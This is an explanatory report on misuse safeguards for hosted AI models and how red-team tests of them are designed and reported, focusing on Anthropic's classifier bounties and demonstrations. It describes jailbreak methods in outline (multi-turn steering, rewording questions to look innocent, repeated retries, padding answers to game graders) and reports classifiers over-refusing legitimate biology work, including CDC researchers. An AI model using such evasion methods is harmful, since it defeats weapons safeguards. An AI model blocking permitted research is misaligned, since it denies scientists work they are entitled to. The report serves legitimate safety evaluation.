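# Red-teaming misuse safeguards on hosted AI models, and how much of it developers should disclose

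## What do safeguards on a hosted AI model protect against?

Misuse safeguards are technical and procedural measures to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Developers of the strongest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use them because the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help somebody who wants to build a weapon. These developers also pay people to attack the safeguards and see what gets through, which is called red-teaming. Biological weapons are the main worry, followed by cyberattacks. The evidence on cyberattacks is often better because a tester can watch a model break into a computer in a closed environment, whereas nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon from start to finish.

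### Hosted models and released weights

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer cannot see what people ask the copies or withdraw them, and cannot rely on their refusals, because brief fine-tuning (extra training) on a small dataset can remove them.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API (the interface through which other software sends requests). The developer can therefore filter inputs and outputs, keep records, close accounts, and replace a filter without retraining the model. But anyone who stole the weights could run the model without these safeguards. When Anthropic introduced its stronger "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it paired the filters with more than 100 security controls, including limits on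 how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, these limits make stealing them slower and easier to notice.

No developer can fix the other limit alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, points out that a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, so safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once another developer trains an equally able model without any. The brief therefore also recommends defences outside AI, such as having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

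### What happens to a request

The developer can screen the account behind a request, by turning away users in sanctioned countries or asking for proof of identity before giving access to certain capabilities. Users can evade these checks by hiding their location with a VPN or using a stolen identity. In July 2025 the Forum still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed. About a year later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had programmes that vet users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

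The next safeguard is training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Developers first train it to imitate example refusals. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the kind of answer that human raters prefer, or that another AI system picks by applying written principles. Some add adversarial training, in which they collect attacks and train the model to resist them. These methods change how the model behaves but leave most of its knowledge in place, so the right prompt can still bring that knowledge out.

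Developers add safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems. One checks the request to the model and another checks the model's answer. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless prompts and answers, and they block a narrow class of information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the general public in November 2026, stop a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

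Classifiers also block legitimate work, a good deal of it in biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June launch announcement, said that the company had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but counts of blocked requests can't show whether they still stop attackers as well.

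Some misuse is visible only across several exchanges. A user can split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless, or spread them over several accounts, and a filter that checks one exchange at a time will miss the pattern. So developers also run slower checks over stored conversations, and Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. The Forum acknowledges that it is hard to define an abusive pattern without intruding on privacy or flagging ordinary research.

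Reviewers' findings can lead to a ban. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). These users had more expertise than the amateurs usually pictured as attackers. An Associated Press story on the same disclosure, carried by WDBO, says Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how often this happens.

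A developer that hosts its model can also repair its safeguards after learning of a working attack, whether through monitoring or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic generates synthetic attacks that resemble the working one and trains a new classifier on them. A developer that has released its model's weights cannot make such repairs to the copies other people run, because it cannot update them.

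The Forum recommends stacking these layers because each one misses some attacks, and different layers should miss different ones. If two independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. In practice the layers are probably less independent, because a classifier is often itself a language model, and a disguised request that gets past the main model may well get past the classifier too.

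### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few behaviours, so it may extract the answer to one forbidden question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Testers differ on how many requests count as "most", so a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak means little unless the testers give their threshold.

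Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards against universal jailbreaks. They are meant to stop the model from assisting with "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows" in ways that add to what a person could do without a language model. They are not meant to stop narrow jailbreaks or withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent.

The reasoning is that a biological weapon is a long project. Somebody with modest training would need help with planning, laboratory technique and failed experiments, and could not list all the questions in advance. A universal jailbreak would let them ask each question as it came up, whereas with narrow jailbreaks they would have to search for a new one each time, and each failed attempt would leave a trace in the logs.

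Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs answers to 40 questions that the classifiers would block. Each question takes a new jailbreak, and each search for one carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and closes the account. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of getting all 40 answers unnoticed. A universal jailbreak, which works on all 40 questions, takes only one search and raises that chance to 95%, though later review of the logs could still catch the use.

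This calculation favors the developer because it leaves out attackers who open new accounts and trained people who need fewer answers. The largest gap in the argument seems to be that it also leaves out people who split the project into innocent-looking pieces and so never need a jailbreak.

### One model, several products

People speak of "the safeguards on" a model as though there were one set, but a developer usually sells the same model in several deployment configurations. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable carries strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everybody; Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted organisations. In November 2026 customers could reach this one model in at least these ways:

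- Anthropic's own apps and API, as Fable, with the full classifiers.
- Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, which also offer Fable.
- Business accounts with zero data retention. For these Anthropic is trying out a system that runs automated monitoring on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Eligible customers can keep zero retention before they adopt it, and until then log review is presumably thin.
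- Mythos, for organisations that the Life Sciences or Cyber Verification Program has approved.
- Claude Security, a code-scanning product that lets Enterprise customers use Mythos for that job without going through the cyber programme.

OpenAI has similar tiers. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model tested on medicinal chemistry and genomics. (A system card is a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.) For cybersecurity, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

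Vetting changes what an attacker has to beat, from the filter on the public product to, largely, the application process or the honesty of someone already approved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested using the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for staff who handle dangerous material. That seems sensible for large firms but less helpful for small laboratories that have no such protocols.

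Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further), and the Forum warns that refusal training may hold up less well in fine-tuned models.

Developers can also overlook a route to the model. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with its biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on chats with contractors. There were 133 million such chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's own report. Red-teaming the public app during those eleven months would not have revealed this gap.

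### Why the case for release now rests on safeguards

A developer can defend a release by showing that the model is too weak to help with a weapon. If it can't show that, it has to show that people can't easily get that help. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but it applied them anyway and kept the option of removing them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic said that without safeguards people could use Fable 5's capabilities to cause serious damage, and presented it as a model it had "made safe for general use".

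The US government seems to have accepted this form of argument, at least for cybersecurity. It restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Mythos became available again later, to a smaller group of users.

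Developers could instead try to filter dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it, but much of that biology is also useful. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the Financial Times, in the article that The Irish Times carried, that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The Forum adds that a model may develop a worrying capability by combining training data that looks harmless.

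A model's capability rating determines how much protection its safeguards must provide. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5, the model that answers Fable's blocked biology questions, as CB-1. In June 2026 it rated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again "with some uncertainty". Anthropic changed its definition of the novel-weapons threshold during the year, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so ratings from different months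 may not use quite the same threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two roughly matching levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before release. Critical covers highly dangerous new threats, or a model that could carry out the whole process with little human involvement. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate evaluations for High and Critical.

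The upper threshold, CB-2, is the contested one. Anthropic classified Mythos 5.2 as below it in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews model cards in detail, agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to the model's card, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, but no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed the threshold.

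More automated testing may not settle the question soon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, two Mythos models before the one Anthropic released in November. The remaining evidence comes mostly from exercises with human experts, which are slow and expensive. Researchers also can't run the decisive experiment: "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon", Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times.

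## How is a red-team test of safeguards designed?

A red-team test measures whether people can get a hosted model to give answers it is supposed to withhold, and how much work that takes. The result depends heavily on what the organisers decide before testing starts.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists those safeguards, uses red-teaming and other methods to gather evidence that they are good enough, plans to reassess them regularly, and decides whether the evidence and the plan suffice.

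*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer would run a red-team test and base a safety case on it, which is a structured argument that risk is below a stated level. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that Anthropic ran on a prototype of its classifiers.

### State what the safeguards must achieve

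The institute suggests that developers turn their rules for users into requirements on the safeguards. For example, a rule against carrying out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. Developers should also say which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy called for red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly added to their ability to cause catastrophic harm. Testers would still have to decide what access is realistic and how often attackers must succeed to count as doing so consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that quotes this passage, found no numerical threshold that the safeguards had to meet.

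Clymer and colleagues describe the attacker more specifically, as a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A test built around this person gives little evidence about trained scientists like those Anthropic blocked in 2026, who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Novices can't check the model's answers, so Sharma and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it is also reliable and produces detailed answers.

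Testers should be better at breaking safeguards than the imagined attacker, so that the test overstates how easily a novice would get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors based on their record of evading safeguards. But a skilled jailbreaker may know no biology, in which case someone else has to judge whether the model's answers are useful.

### List the safeguards and choose which to test

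The institute sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards limit what a person with access can get from the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups working over time. A developer that sells one model in several configurations needs a list of safeguards for each configuration.

Attacking the whole product can also reveal flaws that attacking only the filter would miss. In Anthropic's test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, until the company traced the result to a programming error. The filter had correctly flagged the answer, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) to the user.

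Account bans are awkward to include in a red-team test. If the developer bans testers, the testers spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. If it doesn't, the test leaves out a safeguard that would slow a real attacker down. Clymer and colleagues propose telling testers when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a tester takes ten hours to get a set of answers and triggers three bans, and the separate team needs eight hours for each new account, the developer records 34 hours of attack effort. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't try.

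The patching schedule needs a similar correction. The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and a tester with a universal jailbreak could get answers to every request on the list before the next update. A novice working in a laboratory could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, in addition to the daily updates, the developer patches whenever a tester has obtained three answers.

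### Gather evidence: the requests and the rubric

Threat-modelling experts, who study how a given kind of attack would unfold, write the harmful requests. The requests should represent the points where the imagined attacker would need help. Anthropic used ten questions about CBRN weapons, which it picked so that the information would not itself be hazardous. Only four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, against more than 30 for the easiest, so ten questions like the easiest one would have made the same safeguards look much worse.

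When there are many routes to harm, no list of requests can cover them all, so Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing requests that are unusually easy or close to harmless work. If testers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the others answered either.

Stand-in questions create another difficulty, because testers may know the answers or be able to look them up. The most realistic test hides the answers and penalises every wrong submission, since a novice who acted on bad information would lose time. In their main version, Clymer and colleagues hide the answers but let testers submit every five minutes without penalty. A developer could also give testers the answers at the start, which makes the attack easier and the test more cautious. The developer would then have to disqualify anyone who pasted the answer into the prompt and got the model to repeat it.

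The organisers must next decide how much detail counts as a breach, because a model can respond to a forbidden question with something vague, wrong or freely available. Both papers compare answers with those of a safeguards-off model, a version of the same model that answers everything. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the safeguards-off model gives. This keeps the developer from crediting its safeguards when a jailbreak fails only because the model doesn't know the answer.

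Anthropic collected answers to each question from a model with its safeguards off. A language model turned these answers into a checklist of key facts, and another graded each submission by how many of the facts it contained. An answer counted toward payment if it scored at least half the average for the safeguards-off answers. Anthropic later applied a stricter standard that required a similar level of detail. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions by the looser standard, but none answered more than five by the stricter one.

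Testers can game a grading checklist. The most successful ones reworded questions to sound innocent, or drew out very long answers that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading was the weakest component, not the classifiers. This is plausible for the long answers but less convincing for the rewording, because a real attacker could also reword questions and would keep whatever facts came back. For later automated tests, they changed the rubric so that an answer needed to cover only 25% of the topics on the checklist, but had to include at least two harmful ones and address the original question.

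Comparing a jailbreak's answer with the safeguards-off model's answer also can't show whether the answer would work. If the safeguards-off model gives wrong instructions, a jailbreak that extracts the same wrong instructions gets the top score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises more generally for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone checks whether a person could use it.

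A hypothetical test shows how much the rubric matters. A tester finds one technique and applies it to ten harmful requests. Measured against the model with its safeguards off, the answers to requests 1 to 10 score 95%, 90%, 85%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 55%, 30% and 10%.

| Score at which an answer counts | Requests answered | Universal jailbreak, if that means 8 of 10? | Universal jailbreak, if that means 10 of 10? |
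|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 8 | Yes | No |
| 80% | 3 | No | No |

A developer that uses the 80% rubric can truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, while an outside tester scoring the same ten answers can truthfully report that someone did, if the tester uses the 50% rubric and requires success on eight requests. A developer that chooses its rubric after seeing the scores can therefore choose which result to report.

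Now suppose a biologist reads the answers and finds that numbers 7 and 8 scored 55% only because of padding. Under the 50% rubric, the technique now gets answers to six requests, so the outside tester no longer has a universal jailbreak.

The count also treats all requests as equally important. If request 10 covers a step that the attacker can't learn anywhere else, the technique may not help them much, even by the loosest rubric. If requests 1 to 3 cover the difficult steps and the other seven cover steps found in textbooks, the failure is serious, but the strictest rubric gives a reassuringly low count of three.

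### Choose the testers and their terms

Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will. Anthropic described its system to the participants, told them which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme let them try once more. Real attackers don't have their answers graded. Clymer and colleagues also propose giving testers a budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets and letting them take the requests in any order, whereas an attacker needs the answers roughly in sequence.

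Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. An answer qualified for payment once it had half as much detail as the model gave with its safeguards off. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid to look for them.

The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours of red-teaming is the low end of an estimate. Anthropic used usage logs and participants' own reports of their hours to estimate a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It counted about 183 active participants, so each spent roughly 26 hours on average, well short of the two weeks or more that the attacker spends in Clymer and colleagues' example. A large total can come from many people trying their ideas without anyone persisting for as long as a determined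 attacker would.

Testers also need a reason to succeed. Employees may not want to delay their own company's launch, especially if they own shares in it. Clymer and colleagues would bar testers from holding equity, pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, and drop those who do much worse than their peers. They also wouldn't let the developer train its safeguards on the testers' prompts, except through the ordinary patching process. Otherwise the safeguards might become tuned to these testers' habits and perform better in the test than against other attackers.

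The institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. But a contractor who hopes to be hired again has some reason not to embarrass the client, so third parties may not be independent.

Contracted experts can work under confidentiality agreements with material a developer wouldn't show the public. They can also notice dangers nobody had listed in advance. David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, said that one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. His confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot, and he thought the safety measures the company later added were inadequate. But a handful of experts will have a limited number of ideas, and most biologists have little practice at jailbreaking.

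Bounty programmes bring in more people and pay them for results. Anthropic's 405 participants, chosen from 800 applicants, included academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Such a group should find odd tricks that a small team would miss. But participants will also look for the easiest route to a payout, which may not be the attack that matters most, and someone who can sell a jailbreak for more elsewhere may never report it.

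Open competitions skip most of the vetting and can have a large number of people test many models under the same rules. The UK institute helped run and judge one, the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, according to Professional Security. Organisers can hardly give strangers real questions about weapons, or a model without safeguards to compare answers with. Competitions are therefore good at finding general weaknesses, but probably poor at showing whether someone could use a weakness to get a complete answer to a hard biology question.

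In an automated search, a program generates and tries large numbers of attacks. Anthropic gives a model with its safeguards turned off descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asks it to write new attacks, including some that run over several exchanges. This method finds variations on known tricks with little effort but misses new kinds of tricks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated assessments as broad and reproducible, but limited at modelling the back-and-forth of real misuse. They should get better at this as attacking models improve.

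### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Developers can also replay a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic built a list of 5,681 jailbreak attempts, using techniques it had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The classifiers raised the share of attempts that the model refused from 14% to over 95%. Replaying a list takes little effort, and a developer can run the same one after each update to see whether anything has got worse.

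But a fixed list of attacks can't capture how a person changes approach after a refusal, and a list of single prompts can't represent an attack that builds over several turns. Digital Trends, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of several chatbots within five turns by steering the conversation gradually.

Retrying alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose safeguards block 99% of the attacks on a list, and each of an attacker's attempts has the same 1% chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 of them has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Bans and patches exist largely to stop people from making so many attempts.

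Recorded attacks are also shaped by the safeguards they were written to evade. When Anthropic replayed a sample of prompts from its bounty programme on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% succeeded. Anthropic's researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers on, 0.5% succeeded, which should be compared with the 16% baseline rather than with 100%.

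An adaptive test is closer to a real attack but harder to repeat. A second group of testers may differ from the first in skill or luck, so a better result the second time doesn't prove that the safeguards improved. The institute accepts both red-teaming and tests on existing datasets as evidence.

### Count the legitimate requests that get blocked

A robustness figure means little unless the developer also reports the false-positive rate, because a filter can be perfectly robust by blocking every request. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block.

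The prototype that withstood Anthropic's bounty programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But this version guarded against chemical weapons only, and Anthropic tested it with automated attacks instead of human testers. Human testers spent thousands of hours red-teaming the prototype, but the paper's abstract mentions this alongside the 0.38-point increase, so readers could easily assume both describe the same system.

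The average also depends on whose requests are included. If one conversation in a hundred is about chemistry, and all the extra refusals occur in those conversations, an overall increase of 0.38 percentage points means that the filter blocks 38% of them. The real figure is presumably much lower, but the paper reports that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

A public health case shows why this matters. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Other accounts differ on how severe the effect was. Digital Trends writes that the restrictions "reportedly interfered" with the researchers, while The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* says Claude blocked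 them. Neither article says how many requests failed, how long the trouble lasted, or which outbreak it was. It may have been the one for which the CDC (2026) ended its response in June.

A few hundred blocked requests from the CDC could matter more than a much larger number of blocked homework questions, but an average false-positive rate hides them. To catch such cases, a developer needs a set of legitimate requests written by working scientists and chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. It should run them on the configuration those scientists use, because the looser filters for a vetted laboratory will have a different false-positive rate from the public app's filters.

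Better classifiers can't remove the problem entirely, because a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon may ask the same question. A filter that uses only the text can't tell them apart, so the developer has to decide whether it would rather refuse the scientist or answer the person pursuing a weapon.

Developers seem to choose differently. Anthropic bars dual-use biology on Claude Fable 5, whereas OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that its models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers (The Decoder, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Journal). If both companies published only the share of attacks they block, the stricter one could look better because it turns more people away.

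Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by first setting limits on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests the system refuses. On one set of everyday conversations, for example, that rate could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points. They then chose the classifier settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. Other developers could compare their safeguards in the same way if they agreed on which harmless requests to use.

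### Plan to test again, then decide

Safeguards can become less effective after release even if nobody changes them, because many more people attack them and share what works. The institute therefore asks developers to plan regular reassessments before they release a model. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working throughout the deployment, searching the web for new jailbreaks as an attacker would. If the estimated risk were heading above the developer's limit, the developer would have one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They call the month arbitrary and accept that it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

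The institute's last step is to decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are sufficient. The developer writes down why it believes the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute recommends that outside parties review this justification and that the developer publish a version of it, redacted if necessary.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer must argue that the test requests represent the path to harm, that the tested safeguards were no stronger than the ones in use, and that the testers were more capable than the attackers. The only evidence they list for the first claim is expert assessment. Other experts could look at the same red-team results, decide that the requests don't represent the path to harm, and refuse to approve the release.

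## What have developers reported about their own safeguards?

Anthropic has published red-team results for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can follow one design through repeated attacks and repairs. The main result is usually that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic has changed its definition of "universal" from one publication to the next, and early testers attacked versions that it never sold.

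### The first prototype

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain and produces highly detailed harmful information. When they announced the results in February 2025, they used a stricter standard, which required a single technique to get detailed answers to all ten of the test's questions. None of the 113 reports met this standard, even when an answer needed only half the detail that the model gave with its safeguards off.

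Nine reports reached at least seven out of ten at half detail, and all nine would have counted as universal jailbreaks if Anthropic had taken seven out of ten as "the vast majority". Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores imply. They may be right, but if so, their claim rests on their reading of the answers as well as on the count.

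An attacker can also combine several techniques, so the researchers added up what each participant had extracted across all their reports. The most successful participant got six of the ten answers in about as much detail as the model gives with its safeguards off.

They also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, adding one layer of safeguards at a time. The success rate was 16% with safeguards off, 14% with refusal training, 2% after adding the classifier on requests, and 0.5% after adding the classifier on answers. The small drop from refusal training is a bad sign for any product that relies on it alone.

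### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86%, with refusal training alone, to 4.4%. The paper gives nearly the same figures for its list of 5,681 prompts, so both sets of figures probably describe one experiment. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

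The starting rate is so high because the researchers had removed prompts that failed on a model without safeguards. They had not filtered the bounty participants' prompts this way, so the improved version's 4.4% and the prototype's 0.5% are not comparable, and the higher number doesn't mean the improved version was weaker.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. Sharma and colleagues also used the improved method to train classifiers for the prototype's full range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but these had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic, more than four times the 0.38-point figure. Anthropic's announcement included the 0.38-point figure but not the 1.74% rate.

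### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants whether they had passed. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. They considered a second borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of the last answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their techniques didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic therefore reported one universal jailbreak, although four people had defeated the safeguards on every question. The distinction is reasonable if the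 worry is a technique that spreads online and works for anybody who copies it, but it matters less if an attacker is willing to rework the technique.

Anthropic described the event as 339 people attacking the system for about 3,700 hours. In its own chart, 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question. The four winners were therefore four of 339 people who had already obtained one forbidden answer. This also means that hundreds of people were able to find a narrow jailbreak within a week.

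Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) estimates how much effort the attacks took. Each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even participants who already had seven answers spent at least three more hours on the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

Two features of the demonstration made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Real attackers have no grader, and would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were any good. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could have patched them or investigated users who kept triggering them. On the other hand, someone with more at stake might have persisted longer than the participants, who were hobbyists and professionals competing for prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. Anthropic announced the prizes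 only on the third day, and eventually paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic also argues that the jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers scored on average between 59% and 75% of what the model scored with its safeguards off. On the second question they scored higher than the safeguards-off model, 4.8 against 4.4, which doesn't fit Anthropic's statement that the safeguards-off scores were consistently much higher. The comparison is also weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question and might have got more detail if they had continued.

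The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. With only four winners, a few wrong grades could still have changed the result, so the company regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at the last question.

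### The case for the May 2025 release

Anthropic wrote the May 2025 report to show that its safeguards met its ASL-3 standard, which requires a model to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. It rejected stricter readings that would require the safeguards to work every time or to cover unlikely paths.

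Anthropic used a third definition here, in which a "highly effective universal jailbreak" extracts detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for the majority of questions in a domain. Requiring a majority is less strict than requiring all ten questions, but "highly effective" adds a condition on quality. Anthropic treats both universality and effectiveness as matters of degree, and it did not set a score above which a jailbreak would count.

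Most of the human red-teaming behind the report was on earlier versions. The release classifiers were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust as a result. To compare the versions, it replayed attacks from the bounty programme that had extracted at least half the detail the model gives with safeguards off. The prototype blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. In another test, Anthropic used known jailbreaking techniques to turn 25 harmful biology questions into 10,000 prompts, and the release candidate blocked 99.7%. These are good results, but none of the attacks were designed for the new classifiers.

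Anthropic also checked whether the filters covered the right subjects. The filters blocked every item from its internal trial on planning a biological attack, but only 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which are other researchers' tests of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic hadn't expected to reach 100% on these tests, because they leave out the most dangerous questions. The lower figures therefore don't necessarily mean the filters have a gap, and a filter that blocked every question in the two tests would probably also block a good deal of legitimate biology.

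Testers in the bounty programme and other red-teaming found several techniques that extracted relevant information from the release candidate. In most cases the information was much worse than an unguarded model would have given. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all the techniques, but published no figures on how well the fixes withstood further attacks.

It did publish a test of its repair method on older data. It took about 16,000 prompts from the bounty programme, split them by date, and had language models write variations on the attacks in the earlier half. It then trained a new classifier on the variations. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it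 into production could take days.

Both halves came from one programme and presumably from many of the same people, who would have reused their favourite techniques. The test therefore shows that Anthropic can quickly block variations on an attack it has seen. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, some of which Anthropic expects will need entirely new defences.

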